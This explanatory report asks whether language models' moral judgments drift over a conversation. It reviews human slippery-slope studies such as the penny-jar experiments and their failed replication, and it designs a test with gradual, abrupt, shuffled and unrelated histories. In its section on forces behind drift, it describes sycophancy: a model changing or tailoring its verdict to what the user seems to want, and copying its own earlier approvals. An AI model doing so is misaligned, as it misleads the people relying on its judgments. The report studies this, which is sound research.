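# Do language models' moral judgments drift over a conversation as people's do?

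## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Companies use such models as judges to review code, moderate comments and mark exam answers. Temkit (2026) points out in *AMEL* that the usual choice is to run many items through one conversation, because a fresh conversation for each item costs more. This raises a worry that people already have about human judges. Someone who has approved a series of acts, each slightly worse than the last, may approve one that they would have rejected without that gradual build-up. Does a language model's moral judgment shift over a conversation in the same way?

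Suppose a company has a chat model check expense claims. In one conversation, an employee's first claim matches the receipts. Each later claim exceeds the receipts by slightly more than the one before, until the last is for 40% more than the employee spent. In another conversation, every claim matches the receipts except the last, which is the same 40% claim, word for word. After each claim, the model has to say whether the claim is acceptable. The question is whether the model judges the last claim differently in the two conversations.

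The last claim is the *target case*, which is identical in every conversation. The *conversation history* is everything before it, including both the user's turns and the model's. The target case has a *gradual history* in the step-by-step conversation and an *abrupt history* in the one with the sudden jump. In the *no-history condition*, the conversation contains only the target case.

Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, describe a similar example involving a person, an accountant who audits the same valuable client for four years. In one version, the client's statements are clean for three years and break the law in the fourth. In the other, they stretch the rules a bit further each year and reach the same violation in the fourth. Gino and Bazerman expected the accountant to be much less likely to refuse to sign in the second version, and they tested this on people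 who had to approve estimates of the money in jars of pennies.

### How the history reaches the model

The accountant remembers the earlier years, but a chat model has only the text it receives when it answers. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the developer guide for the Claude models, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that the developer's software sends the full conversation with every request. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes its basic text requests in the same terms. So to judge the seventh claim, the model rereads the first six claims and its own six verdicts as one long input. Its new verdict then joins the input for the eighth. Both companies can also store the conversation on their servers so that the developer doesn't have to resend it, but OpenAI still counts all the earlier text as input each time.

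A model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it turns input into output, don't change during a conversation. Any effect that six padded claims have on the seventh therefore comes from the transcript, and starting a new conversation removes it. This means an experimenter can give the same model the same case hundreds of times, each time with a different history and no memory of the others, which psychologists can't do with people. According to Anthropic's guide, the earlier "assistant" turns need not have come from Claude, so an experimenter can also create a *scripted history* by writing the model's previous answers instead of letting the model produce them.

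The fresh conversation must contain no context from earlier chats, which consumer apps often carry over. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that past chats can inform new ones, and according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, memory is on by default for individual plans. A manager who pastes the 40% claim into a new chat may therefore also be giving the model context from last week's approvals. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* describes an unpersonalized mode that leaves out memory, apart from limited safety uses. A developer can isolate the target case better by sending a request that contains nothing else.

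In a long conversation, the model may no longer see all of the history. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines the *context window* as all the text a model can refer to while it writes a reply, and likens it to working memory. Near the limit, a service may summarise the older turns or drop the oldest first. In the expense case, that could remove the accurate claims and leave the padded ones. A handful of short claims comes nowhere near a current model's limit, but even then two models with the same visible transcript may be working from different text. Many models reason in writing before they answer, and newer Claude models keep that reasoning from earlier turns in their input by default, while many older ones strip it out.

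### In-context learning

Earlier text can change a model's behaviour a great deal, and researchers call this *in-context learning*. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term narrowly, for cases where the prompt supplies a few worked examples and the model generalises from them without further training. For example, if the prompt gives "hello" and "thank you", each followed by the French, then "goodbye" followed by a blank, the model fills in the French for "goodbye". Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, argue for a much wider sense that covers any learned use of earlier material in a sequence to predict what comes later. Following an instruction, playing a role and working out what a pronoun refers to would all count. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, call the mechanisms behind in-context learning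 still largely unknown. They show mathematically that running a prompt with its context gives the same result as running it without the context but with slightly altered weights in part of the network. The alteration is a way of describing a single computation, and the stored weights do not change.

The expense conversation has the same layout as the list of French phrases. It alternates between claims and verdicts, and ends with a claim that has no verdict yet. A model could treat the earlier pairs as examples of what this company accepts, although nobody meant them that way.

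### Drift and the forces behind it

In this report, *drift* means a change in the judgment of the same target case caused by the conversation history. If the model rejects the 40% claim in a fresh conversation and accepts it after the gradual history, its judgment has drifted. *Drift No More?* (2025) uses the word for a gradual departure from a fixed goal, as when a model told to keep its answers short starts to exceed the word limit once conflicting requests about style accumulate. If an expense checker gradually moved from one-word verdicts to long explanations but its verdicts stayed the same, it would have drifted only in this second sense.

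Some changes of judgment are justified. Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, give the example of a promise to meet a friend for coffee, which one ought to keep until one learns on the way that one's child has had a medical emergency. They hold that a sound moral reasoner should respond to new facts like this and ignore irrelevant matters, such as the order in which the considerations arrive. If the employee mentions in the fourth turn that the company has agreed to a flat 40% allowance for travel, a model that accepts the last claim has not drifted, because the case itself has changed. The distinction can be hard to draw, because a run of approved padded claims might itself be evidence that the company tolerates padding, and a new employee might infer the same thing. A test has to rule out that inference, for instance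 by stating the expense policy.

Drift can go in either direction. *Sequential biases on subjective judgments* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2018) uses the standard terms from the study of perception, *assimilation* and *contrast*. Assimilation is a shift towards the earlier cases or verdicts. For example, after several approved claims with nearly as much padding, the model approves the 40% claim as well. Contrast is a shift away from the earlier cases, as when the 40% claim looks worse after a row of scrupulously accurate claims than it would have alone. People's moral judgments also show contrast. In one experiment in *Reluctance to Downplay* (Geiser, Silver and Small, 2025), people assigned more punishment in a grave case of sexual misconduct when they had judged a milder case first.

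Both can operate at once, because a judge who works through a series has two things to be influenced by, the previous item and the previous answer. Huang and colleagues separate the two with a regression that goes back to Jesteadt, Luce and Green in 1977:

$$J_n = \gamma + \alpha_0 P_n + \alpha_1 P_{n-1} + \beta_1 J_{n-1} + \varepsilon$$

$P_n$ is the amount of padding in the current claim, and $J_n$ is the severity rating that the model gives it. $P_{n-1}$ and $J_{n-1}$ are the padding and rating of the previous claim, $\gamma$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon$ is random error. A negative $\alpha_1$ means contrast with the previous claim, and a positive $\beta_1$ means assimilation to the previous rating. Both effects appear together when people rate a series of faces for attractiveness.

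If the model is more lenient at the end of the gradual expense conversation than at the end of the other, the gradual history may have made it more lenient, or contrast with the accurate claims in the other conversation may have made it stricter there. Only a comparison with the no-history condition can distinguish these explanations.

The remaining terms name possible causes. A *reference point* is the level of conduct that a judge treats as normal and compares new cases with. Gino and Bazerman draw on the "induction mechanism", an idea from earlier work on ethics, in which people use past actions as benchmarks for new ones. They reason that if last year's conduct was acceptable, something only slightly different must be acceptable too. An expense checker whose reference point had shifted would compare the 40% claim with the previous claim and see only a small difference, even if the claim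 was far from what the receipts showed.

*In-context consistency* is a model's tendency to continue the pattern of answers already in the conversation. For example, an expense checker that has written "acceptable" six times writes it a seventh time because of the first six, whatever the seventh claim contains. Researchers have given this tendency several names. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes models that copy their own earlier replies as if they were worked examples. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) uses "contextual inertia" for the tendency to stick to earlier reasoning even where it is partly invalid or out of date. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) studies the same sort of persistence and looks for its trace in the model's internal states. In-context consistency concerns the answers already given,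 whereas a reference point concerns the conduct being judged. In the gradual expense conversation, the padding and the approvals build up together, so one cannot tell from the verdicts alone which of the two caused them.

*Sycophancy* is a shift in an answer towards what the user appears to believe or want. For example, the employee writes "I think rounding up is only fair", and the model accepts a claim it would otherwise have rejected. Tennant and colleagues distinguish a model that changes its verdict to suit the user from one that also tailors its justification, which is harder to spot because each answer looks well argued on its own. Temkit separates sycophancy from the effect of a model's own earlier answers by leaving every user opinion out of the prompts. The expense conversations don't separate the two as cleanly, because an employee who keeps sending padded claims has shown what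 they want without stating a view.

### Approving, complying and acting

"The model accepted the 40% claim" could describe three different events.

- *Approval* is judging an act acceptable. The manager forwards the employee's claim and asks whether it is all right, and the model says yes.
- *Compliance* is doing what a user asks. The employee asks the model to write the claim, with a plausible reason for the extra money, and the model writes it.
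- *Action* is a choice that the model itself carries out. It works as an agent, meaning that it can operate other software, and it decides whether to pay the claim, hold it or report it.

A model's actions can differ from its moral judgments. It could call padding wrong and still write a padded claim on request. It could refuse to write one because the request resembles something it was trained to refuse, even though it now judges padding much less harshly. It could pay a claim that it would have criticised if asked, only because it was instructed to clear the queue.

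In people, a change in one moral response does not reliably carry over to another. Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, reviews the psychology and finds that people show different patterns of answers when asked whether an act is permissible and when asked whether they would do it. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which people discussed moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Their moral ratings moved, but the effect did not extend to punishment. Models' responses may not divide in the same way, but the human findings leave no reason to assume that approval, compliance and action move together, so a claim about one of them needs evidence about that one. This also applies to findings of no drift. If a model's verdicts on other people's expense claims stayed steady, that would not show that it holds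 steady when someone asks it to help pad a claim.

Even when a question asks only about approval, its wording matters. Malle distinguishes between judgments that something is bad, that it is forbidden, that it is morally wrong, and that someone deserves blame for it. Badness comes in degrees, while permissibility is mostly yes or no. A model's rating of the 40% claim could move some way along a ten-point scale without its verdict changing between "reject" and "accept", and a test that recorded only the verdict would miss that change.

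### Whether it shifts, and why

The question therefore has two parts. The first is whether a model judges the same target case differently after a gradual history than after an abrupt one. If it does, the second is whether the shift has a cause like the one in people.

A similar shift in a model would not settle the second part of the question, whether the drift happens as it does in people. Gino and Bazerman explain the human effect partly by benchmarks and partly by a failure to notice, which they compare to the way people miss slow changes in a picture. The second explanation fits a chat model poorly, because the first accurate claim is still in the input, word for word, when the 40% claim arrives. The model might make poor use of that claim, but the claim has not faded as a memory does. A model could also reach the accountant's verdict without changing its standard for expenses, either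 by copying its earlier approvals or by giving the employee what the employee seems to want.

Temkit advises anyone who uses a model as a judge to open a fresh conversation for every item. This works whatever the cause of the drift, because it removes the history. When a conversation has to continue, the choice of remedy also depends on the cause. A reminder of the expense policy ought to help a model whose reference point has moved, but it might do very little for one that is repeating its last six answers.

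## The human effect and how well it has held up

Gino and Bazerman ran the most direct human test of a gradual history against an abrupt one, in four experiments that used jars of pennies in place of the accountant's client. They reported a large effect in all four. Bazerman has since withdrawn support for the paper because a replication failed, so it is important to know what the experiments measured and what other evidence remains without them.

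### The penny jars

In Study 1, 76 people, most of them students, looked at photographs of a jar of pennies on a computer screen and guessed how much money it held. Then, as approvers, they saw a new photograph each round with an estimate under it, and either rejected the estimate or signed a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10%.

The jar always held about $10. For half the approvers, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds, then jumped to about $14 in round 11. For the other half, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round and also reached $14 in round 11. Both groups then saw identical estimates until round 16. The experimenters wrote all of these estimates. Another phase used real guesses from other participants, and participants did not know which phase was which, so the experimenters did not have to lie about the source.

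Approvers earned 4% of each estimate they approved and nothing for a rejection. A computer checked one estimate in ten at random, and an approver lost $5 for having approved one that was more than 10% off. Gino and Bazerman wanted to recreate the position of an auditor, who gains by pleasing the client and runs a small risk of a large penalty. Approving a false $14 estimate earned 56 cents and risked an average fine of 50 cents, so even an approver who was certain that it was false gained 6 cents on average.

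In rounds 11 to 16, the gradual group approved 52% of the inflated estimates and the abrupt group approved 24%. Calculated from the published means and standard deviations, the gap is about 0.86 standard deviations, which is large for a social psychology experiment.

The later studies changed the task or the pay.

| Study | People | What approvers earned | Approved, gradual | Approved, abrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
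| 1 | 76 | 4% of each approved estimate, with a possible fine | 52% | 24% |
| 2 (rounds 11 and 12 only) | 74 | As in Study 1 | 43% | 12% |
| 3, with incentives | 73 | As in Study 1 | 56% | 32% |
| 3, without incentives | 75 | A fixed fee | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 65 | $1 for each correct verdict | 19% | 3% |

In Study 2, participants stopped approving after round 12 and guessed the contents of the jar themselves for the last four rounds. The gradual group guessed $11.14 on average and the abrupt group $10.23. Study 3 removed the financial reason to approve for half of the participants. They approved less overall, but the gap between the gradual and abrupt groups remained. Study 4 paid participants for catching false estimates.

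Study 3 also included two measures of whether people had failed to notice the change. The gradual group decided faster, taking 5.63 seconds on average against the abrupt group's 7.38. Participants then completed word stems such as "CH", which could become "cheat" or "chime". The abrupt group produced more words related to wrongdoing, 1.34 on average against the gradual group's 0.96. Gino and Bazerman concluded that part of the effect happens outside awareness, but neither measure shows that the gradual group was unaware of anything. Surprise explains both results at least as well, since a sudden jump of $4 would slow people down and bring cheating to mind.

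### Tolerance or a changed guess

Nobody in these experiments knew how much the jar held. A run of rising estimates is evidence about the amount, though poor evidence, so a participant who approved $14 may have come to think the jar was fuller than it was, without any change in their moral standard.

Study 2 measured this directly, and beliefs did move. An estimate of $14 is within 10% of the truth only if the jar holds at least $12.73. If the guesses followed a bell curve, their spread suggests that between a tenth and a fifth of the gradual group believed the jar held that much, while almost nobody in the abrupt group did. Honest error could therefore explain a good part of the gradual group's 43% approval rate, but probably not all of it.

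Study 4 looks weaker in this light. Its participants had no reason to approve an estimate they thought was false, and the gradual group approved 19%, about what honest error alone would produce. Gino and Bazerman presented it as support for the slippery slope in ethics, but it may only show that people who have seen a series of rising numbers guess higher.

They did check whether people regard an inflated estimate as a moral matter. A separate group of 36 rated the estimates, and the less accurate an estimate seemed, the less ethical they found it. The correlation was 0.43, which leaves most of the variation unexplained, and some raters may have seen an inaccurate estimate as only a bad guess. The expense case from the introduction is less ambiguous, because the receipts show the true amount and the checker can see them.

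Approval also rose in the abrupt group, from 3% of estimates in round 11 to 24% in round 12 and 37% in round 16. Gino and Bazerman suggest that these people either adapted to the misconduct or began to doubt their first judgment. Only round 11 properly compares a gradual history with an abrupt one, because from round 12 onwards both groups had already seen a $14 estimate. In that round of Study 1, ten of the 38 people in the gradual group approved the estimate, against one of 38 in the abrupt group. The difference is in the same direction as the headline result, but eleven approvals are limited evidence for a general claim about moral judgment.

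None of the four studies had a no-history condition, so the gap could also come from extra strictness in the abrupt group.

The paper also contains statistical errors. For Study 2, it reports a chi-squared value of 24.10 based on 200 decisions, but 74 people made two decisions each, for a total of 148. The reported value is exactly what you get by entering 43% and 12% as 43 and 12 people out of 100. The correct counts give about 17.8, which would still be very unlikely by chance. However, this test treats each person's two decisions as if they came from different people, and the corresponding tests in Studies 3 and 4 do the same with each person's six decisions. Mistakes like these are common and don't indicate whether the data are genuine.

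### The failed replication

On 25 February 2025, Bazerman posted a statement about the paper on Many Co-Authors, a site where researchers who published with Gino record who handled the data for each study. He had taken part in a direct replication of a study from the paper that he called representative, and it did not confirm the original results. "I have lost faith in the paper's claims," he wrote, and he no longer stands by them.

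The statement gives no sample size or effect estimate and doesn't identify which of the four studies the team repeated. With 38 people in each group, the original result was compatible with a true gap of about 0.4 to 1.3 standard deviations. A replication could fail because the true gap was close to zero, because it was real but much smaller than the original estimate, or because the new sample was too small to detect it. Bazerman evidently found the result convincing enough to abandon the paper. Without the numbers, the size of the effect is unknown and may be zero.

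Many Co-Authors also has a nearly identical statement by Bazerman, with the same date, about a different paper, *Nameless Plus Harmless = Blameless* (Gino, Shu and Bazerman, 2010). That statement links to a replication record. The two statements are easy to confuse, and figures from the 2010 paper's replication would not be evidence about the penny jars.

The original data can't easily settle the matter either. According to Bazerman's Many Co-Authors entries for the 2009 paper, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and Bazerman did not have the raw data and does not have what is needed to reproduce the published results.

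Gino's involvement matters because Harvard found research misconduct in her other work. Amabile, Kaplan and Cole (2023), in *Final Report of Investigation Committee Concerning Allegations against Professor Francesca Gino*, found that she committed misconduct "intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly" on all five allegations they examined. They applied a preponderance of the evidence standard and were not unanimous on one allegation. A 2022 inquiry memorandum filed with the report lists papers from 2014, 2015 and 2020. The Boston broadcaster GBH adds one that Gino wrote with Bazerman, on whether people are more honest if they sign a form before filling it in. The allegations began with the Data Colada bloggers. Their post *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2023) introduced their evidence of fraud in four papers. The 2009 paper is not one of the four, and Harvard's findings don't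 show that anyone fabricated its data.

Gino denies the allegations and sued Harvard, which revoked Gino's tenure in May 2025. In early November 2026, a federal judge ruled for Harvard on all eight claims without a trial (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial*). Later that month, Gino asked the judge to reconsider the contract claim (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*). The lawsuit is about how Harvard treated Gino, so its outcome won't affect the credibility of the penny-jar results.

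The failed replication and the missing data are reason enough to stop citing the 2009 paper as an established finding. If someone reports that a model drifts "just like people" and means the people in the penny-jar experiment, they are comparing the model with a result that one of the experiment's two researchers no longer believes. And a model that shows no gap between gradual and abrupt histories may not differ from people.

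### Escalation in people's own cheating

Other experiments have tested whether small acts of cheating lead the same person to larger ones. In the four multi-round experiments reported in *The Slippery Slope* (2015), Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues found that people behaved worse when the opportunities to cheat grew step by step. They attribute this to *moral disengagement*, Bandura's term for the ways people excuse conduct they would otherwise condemn. In UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Caution small ethical lapses lead to a slippery slope*, Ordóñez gives "No one got hurt" and "Everyone does it" as typical excuses. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, getting away with something minor makes something serious easier to justify.

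*When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) reports six experiments in which people had repeated chances to cheat. Many reached a point after which they cheated continuously. Gradual change was one of several things that made this transition easier, while drawing people's attention to the selfishness of their behavior made it harder. These results broadly support Welsh and colleagues, but the experiments used a different procedure, and no direct replication of the Welsh experiments seems to have appeared.

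Köbis, van Prooijen, Righetti and Van Lange (2017) found the opposite in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*. Participants played a bidding game in which they could bribe an official to gain an advantage. Some could commit severe bribery straight away, while others first had the chance to commit minor bribery. Across four experiments, participants were more likely to commit severe bribery when the opportunity came abruptly. The payoffs were the same, so money doesn't explain the difference. Jacobs, in *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior*, presented the result as a challenge to the popular idea that people's morals erode gradually.

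The two sets of findings can both be right. A person who bribes once can call it an exception, but that excuse is harder to maintain over a series of bribes. In a task where each step is trivial and nobody else is involved, there may be little to explain away, so the habit can grow. This is a guess made after the fact, and nobody has run both procedures on the same people to see when the effect reverses. The four experiments by Köbis and colleagues replicate one another, which is some reassurance, but they all come from one team and use one kind of game.

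Research on cheating more broadly gives another reason for caution. In a 2019 meta-analysis of hundreds of experiments on dishonesty, Gerlach and colleagues found substantial signs of publication bias for almost every way of measuring dishonesty. A handful of positive papers on escalation is weaker evidence when journals mostly publish positive results.

Even a well-established result about cheating would apply only indirectly to the expense checker. Someone who has pocketed a little money has a motive to find it acceptable, and the excuses that Ordóñez describes protect a person's self-image. Someone judging another person's claims has much less to excuse, apart from having approved the earlier ones. A model that takes actions or grants a series of growing requests is a closer analogue to a person who cheats. Psychologists study growing requests under the name *foot-in-the-door*.

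### Judging a series of cases

In experiments where people judge others' conduct and gain nothing from the verdict, there is little evidence that they gradually become more lenient, and some evidence suggests they become harsher.

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, found that people broadened a category when examples of it became rare. In one set of experiments, people saw a long series of dots, from very blue to very purple, and said whether each was blue. When the experimenters reduced the share of blue dots, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Judgments of whether faces were threatening shifted in the same way, and so did moral judgments. In the moral experiment, participants played members of an ethics committee and decided whether scientists should be allowed to run proposed studies. As clearly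 unethical proposals became rare, participants started to reject ambiguous ones that they would have allowed before. In the dot experiments, the shift persisted even when people were warned about it or paid to stay consistent.

This contrast effect could make an expense checker stricter after a run of accurate claims. But Levari and colleagues found their shift in ambiguous cases, and a claim for 40% more than the receipts is not very ambiguous. People might reject it at the same rate regardless of the claims before it.

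The dot result has held up better than the penny jars, but Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback Moderates the Effect of Prevalence on Perceptual Decisions*, replicated it only when people received no feedback. People who were told after each answer whether they had been right were less willing to report a target when targets were rare. An expense checker that is never told whether its verdicts were correct is in the same position as the people who received no feedback. The ethics-committee experiment, the closest to moral judgment, doesn't appear to have been replicated separately.

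Other studies give people only two or three cases and change their order. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave moral dilemmas, including versions of the trolley problem, to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. In one version, a person can save five people by diverting a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill one. In another, the only way to save the five is to push someone into the trolley's path. Participants who considered pushing first were more likely to treat the two acts as equivalent. Philosophers were as susceptible to order as everyone else, and it affected not only their judgments of the cases but also which general principles they endorsed afterwards.

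Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested philosophers again in 2015, in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, and still found order effects. The effects were no smaller when people were asked to pause and think about other versions of the case, when they were experts on the issue, or when they already held a settled opinion. The same two researchers ran both studies, but other groups have reported order effects with similar dilemmas, and this is among the more reliable findings in the area.

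Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgment*, noticed that in earlier experiments the verdicts that moved were those on acts people normally accept, and that they moved when an act people normally condemn came just before. People who have just condemned pushing a man to his death become less willing to divert the trolley, but those who have just approved of diverting it still condemn the push. This is assimilation of the mild case to the severe one. The direction matters for drift because a gradual history runs from mild to severe, and in that order the verdict on the severe act hardly changed.

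Two dilemmas with a wide moral gap between them are a poor test of gradual change, so this doesn't refute the idea that small steps could succeed where one large step fails. But the best-established order effects don't directly support the claim. The experiment by Geiser and colleagues on sexual misconduct also went from mild to severe, and people punished the severe case more.

### Why a history might move a judgment

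Gino and Bazerman took their benchmark explanation from *Ethical Fading*, by Tenbrunsel and Messick (2004). One simple way to make the idea precise is to let the benchmark $b$ move part of the way towards each new case $x$:

$$b_{n+1} = b_n + \lambda\,(x_n - b_n)$$

The judge objects when $x_n - b_n$, the distance between the case and the benchmark, is too large. The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the benchmark moves. If $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the benchmark starts at $10, the $14 estimate in round 11 of the penny-jar task would be about 80 cents above the gradual group's benchmark and $4 above the abrupt group's. The theory therefore predicts assimilation, with much more approval in the gradual group because $14 now looks nearly normal to them.

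The same formula predicts how the gap between the two groups should change when the target case is repeated, as well as whether there is a gap. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the abrupt group's benchmark catches up quickly, and by round 16 the $14 estimate is only about 13 cents above it. The two groups should by then give nearly the same verdicts, but in Study 1 they were still 24 percentage points apart. A slower benchmark, with $\lambda$ at 0.1, would preserve a gap for longer, but the gradual group would then see the round 11 estimate as $2.60 too high and should object to it. Given the state of the 2009 data, it isn't worth fitting $\lambda$, but a new test could repeat the target case and measure how the gap changes.

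Gino and Bazerman's other explanation, that the judge fails to notice the gradual shift, draws on Simons's work on vision. The judge's standard stays the same. They would reject the last claim if they compared it with the policy, but no single step is large enough to make them check. Like the benchmark account, this predicts leniency after a gradual history but not after an abrupt one, where the jump attracts attention. If the judge had failed to notice the shift, seeing the first claim beside the last should lead them to reject the last one, whereas a judge whose benchmark had moved might still find it normal.

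Parducci's *range-frequency theory*, from the 1960s, gives a different prediction. It holds that people judge an item by its place among the other items they have in mind. The judgment $J$ combines two quantities:

$$J = wR + (1 - w)F$$

$R$ is the item's position in the range, from 0 for the mildest case to 1 for the worst. $F$ is its rank, also from 0 to 1, so an item has a high $F$ if most of the others are milder. The weight $w$ sets how much the range counts, and we can use 0.5 as an example.

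In one batch of six claims, the amounts exceed the receipts by 0, 0, 0, 0, 20 and 40%. The 20% claim lies halfway along the range, so $R$ is 0.5. It ranks fifth of six, so $F$ is 4/5, and $J$ is 0.65. In another batch, the padding is 0, 20, 30, 35, 38 and 40%. $R$ is still 0.5, but the 20% claim now ranks second, so $F$ is 1/5 and $J$ falls to 0.35. The claim looks nearly twice as bad when most of the others are honest as when most are padded. Levari and colleagues found this pattern, and Levari's 2022 paper, *Range-Frequency Effects Can Explain and Eliminate Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, proposed this theory as the explanation.

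Suppose the 40% claim comes at the end of a conversation, and the judge also has two cases in mind from elsewhere, an honest claim and one for double the receipts. With no earlier claims in the conversation, the 40% claim has an $R$ of 0.4 and ranks second of three, which gives a $J$ of 0.45. If five milder claims came before it, $R$ is still 0.4, but the claim ranks seventh of eight and $J$ rises to about 0.63. This is true whether the five were all accurate or rose gradually from 0 to 32%, because the 40% claim ranks above them either way. So the theory predicts that both histories make the 40% claim look worse by the same amount.

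The three explanations therefore disagree about the target case, compared with how it would look alone:

| Explanation | After a gradual history | After an abrupt history | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark follows recent conduct | More lenient (assimilation) | Little change | Yes |
| Small steps go unnoticed | More lenient (assimilation) | Little change | Yes |
| Range-frequency | Harsher (contrast) | Equally harsh (contrast) | No |

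More than one of these could operate in the same person. If a gradually rising benchmark makes someone more lenient by about as much as rank makes them harsher, their verdict after a gradual history will match their verdict with no history. Only the abrupt history will then change the verdict, by making it harsher. Without a no-history condition, researchers could mistake this for a slippery slope.

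## Building a test that separates gradual from abrupt histories

Comparing a gradual history with an abrupt one, as the penny-jar experiments did, can reveal a difference but not its cause. Finding the cause takes extra conditions, which are easy to run on a language model. The test has six steps: write a ladder of cases and have people rate it, fix the target case, build the histories, decide who writes the model's earlier answers, collect the verdict, and analyse the differences.

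### The ladder and the target case

For the expense checker, the six earlier claims might exceed the receipts by 0, 7, 13, 20, 27 and 33%, with the 40% claim as the target. The steps are about equal in money but may be very unequal in severity. Going from 0 to 7% turns an honest claim into a false one, and people may see that as a bigger step than any that follows. The "gradual" history would then contain a jump at its second claim. So the experimenter has to have people rate the cases before giving them to the model, and adjust the amounts until the rated steps are small.

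The order of the claims can also affect raters, so each rater should see them in random order or see only one. Geiser and colleagues assigned 1,168 people to start with either the milder or the graver of two misconduct cases, because they expected condemnation to change more when people moved from the milder case to the graver one than the reverse. In *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, people's views of which treatment was more ethical reversed depending on how they were asked. Raters should therefore answer the same question as the model, and it's worth checking that direct comparisons between pairs of claims give the same order.

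Some ladders will fail this step. Temkit had five outside raters sort 63 test items into clearly good, borderline and clearly bad. Their agreement was 0.69 for meals but only 0.28 for code, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. If raters agree that little about which case is worse, calling a history "gradual" has no clear meaning.

The target case and the instructions around it both have to stay fixed. In one of Temkit's experiments, where the case varied, models judged 21 items in a single conversation, starting with good items, then borderline ones, then bad ones. Rejections rose from 7% at the start to 100% by position 14, which Temkit attributes to drift caused by the models' own answers. But the clearly bad items began at about that position, so a judge with no memory would have produced much the same curve.

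Rewording the target is risky even when the facts stay the same. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models 2,939 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Trivial edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, about as often as verdicts changed when the models were given the same text again. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%.

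Two identically worded claims can still be different cases. If one employee sends all the claims, the 40% claim is a first offence in the abrupt conversation and the latest of several in the gradual one, so a judge with perfectly steady standards could treat the two differently. Assigning each claim to a different employee removes this problem, though the prompt still has to state the expense policy.

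### Five histories

The approval rates in this table are invented, to show how the comparisons work.

| Condition | Turns before the 40% claim | Approval of the 40% claim |
|---|---|---|
| No history | None | 20% |
| Abrupt | Six accurate claims | 12% |
| Gradual | Six claims, with padding rising from 0 to 33% | 30% |
| Shuffled | The same six claims as in the gradual history, in random order | 28% |
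| Unrelated | Six exchanges of the same length on other subjects | 15% |

The no-history condition is the baseline. The unrelated condition controls for having any earlier conversation, which can matter a good deal. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, found that asking one harmless question beforehand made models less likely to grant a request.

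A careful test would use both factual questions and judgments about other matters as the unrelated earlier turns. Factual questions control for the conversation's length, while unrelated judgments also control for the effect of making repeated judgments. Temkit filled 50 earlier turns with either balanced yes-or-no judgments or factual questions, such as the capital of France. Both moved two small models towards "no", but the factual questions moved one model about a quarter as far as the judgments did and the other about 40% as far.

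The shuffled condition is the easiest to leave out, but it is the most important for the question. The six claims in the gradual history exceed the receipts by 16.7% on average, and the six in the abrupt history by 0%, so the histories differ in how much was overclaimed as well as in how gradually the claims rose. The penny-jar experiment had the same problem, since the gradual group had seen higher estimates on average before round 11. Shuffling the gradual history keeps the same claims but removes the steady increase.

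The mix of cases probably matters by itself. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) varied the share of harmful sentences in a long prompt from 5% to 50%. As the share rose, models found more of the harmful sentences and also became more likely to label harmless ones as harmful. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) isolates the mix in a conversation by always placing 100 exchanges before the test question and making 0, 75, 90 or 100% of the answers harmful. In a human experiment, *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, one group saw fewer and fewer statements describing mental illness, while a control group saw a constant mix. All three designs vary what the model or person sees, whereas a test of gradualness has to keep that content the same and vary its order.

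### What each comparison measures

Approval of the target case is $p_0$ with no history, $p_A$ after the abrupt history, $p_G$ after the gradual one, $p_S$ after the shuffled one and $p_U$ after the unrelated one.

| Contrast | Formula | Result in points |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual–abrupt gap | $p_G - p_A$ | +18 |
| Ordering | $p_G - p_S$ | +2 |
| Content | $p_S - p_A$ | +16 |
| Drift after the gradual history | $p_G - p_0$ | +10 |
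| Drift after the abrupt history | $p_A - p_0$ | −8 |
| Any conversation | $p_U - p_0$ | −5 |

The gap between the gradual and abrupt conditions is always the sum of the ordering and content contrasts. Here the gap is 18 points, of which 2 come from the small steps and 16 come from having padded claims and their approvals in the conversation. An employee who sent the same claims in random order would therefore get nearly the same leniency. Someone who ran only the gradual and abrupt conditions couldn't separate the two contributions and might conclude that small steps wear down the model's standards.

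Leniency doesn't explain the whole gap either, because approval rises by 10 points after the gradual history and falls by 8 after the abrupt one. Unrelated conversation lowers approval by 5 points, so perhaps only 3 of the 8 points are due to the accurate claims. That subtraction assumes that six expense claims have the same general effect as six unrelated exchanges, and whether they do depends on which unrelated exchanges are used.

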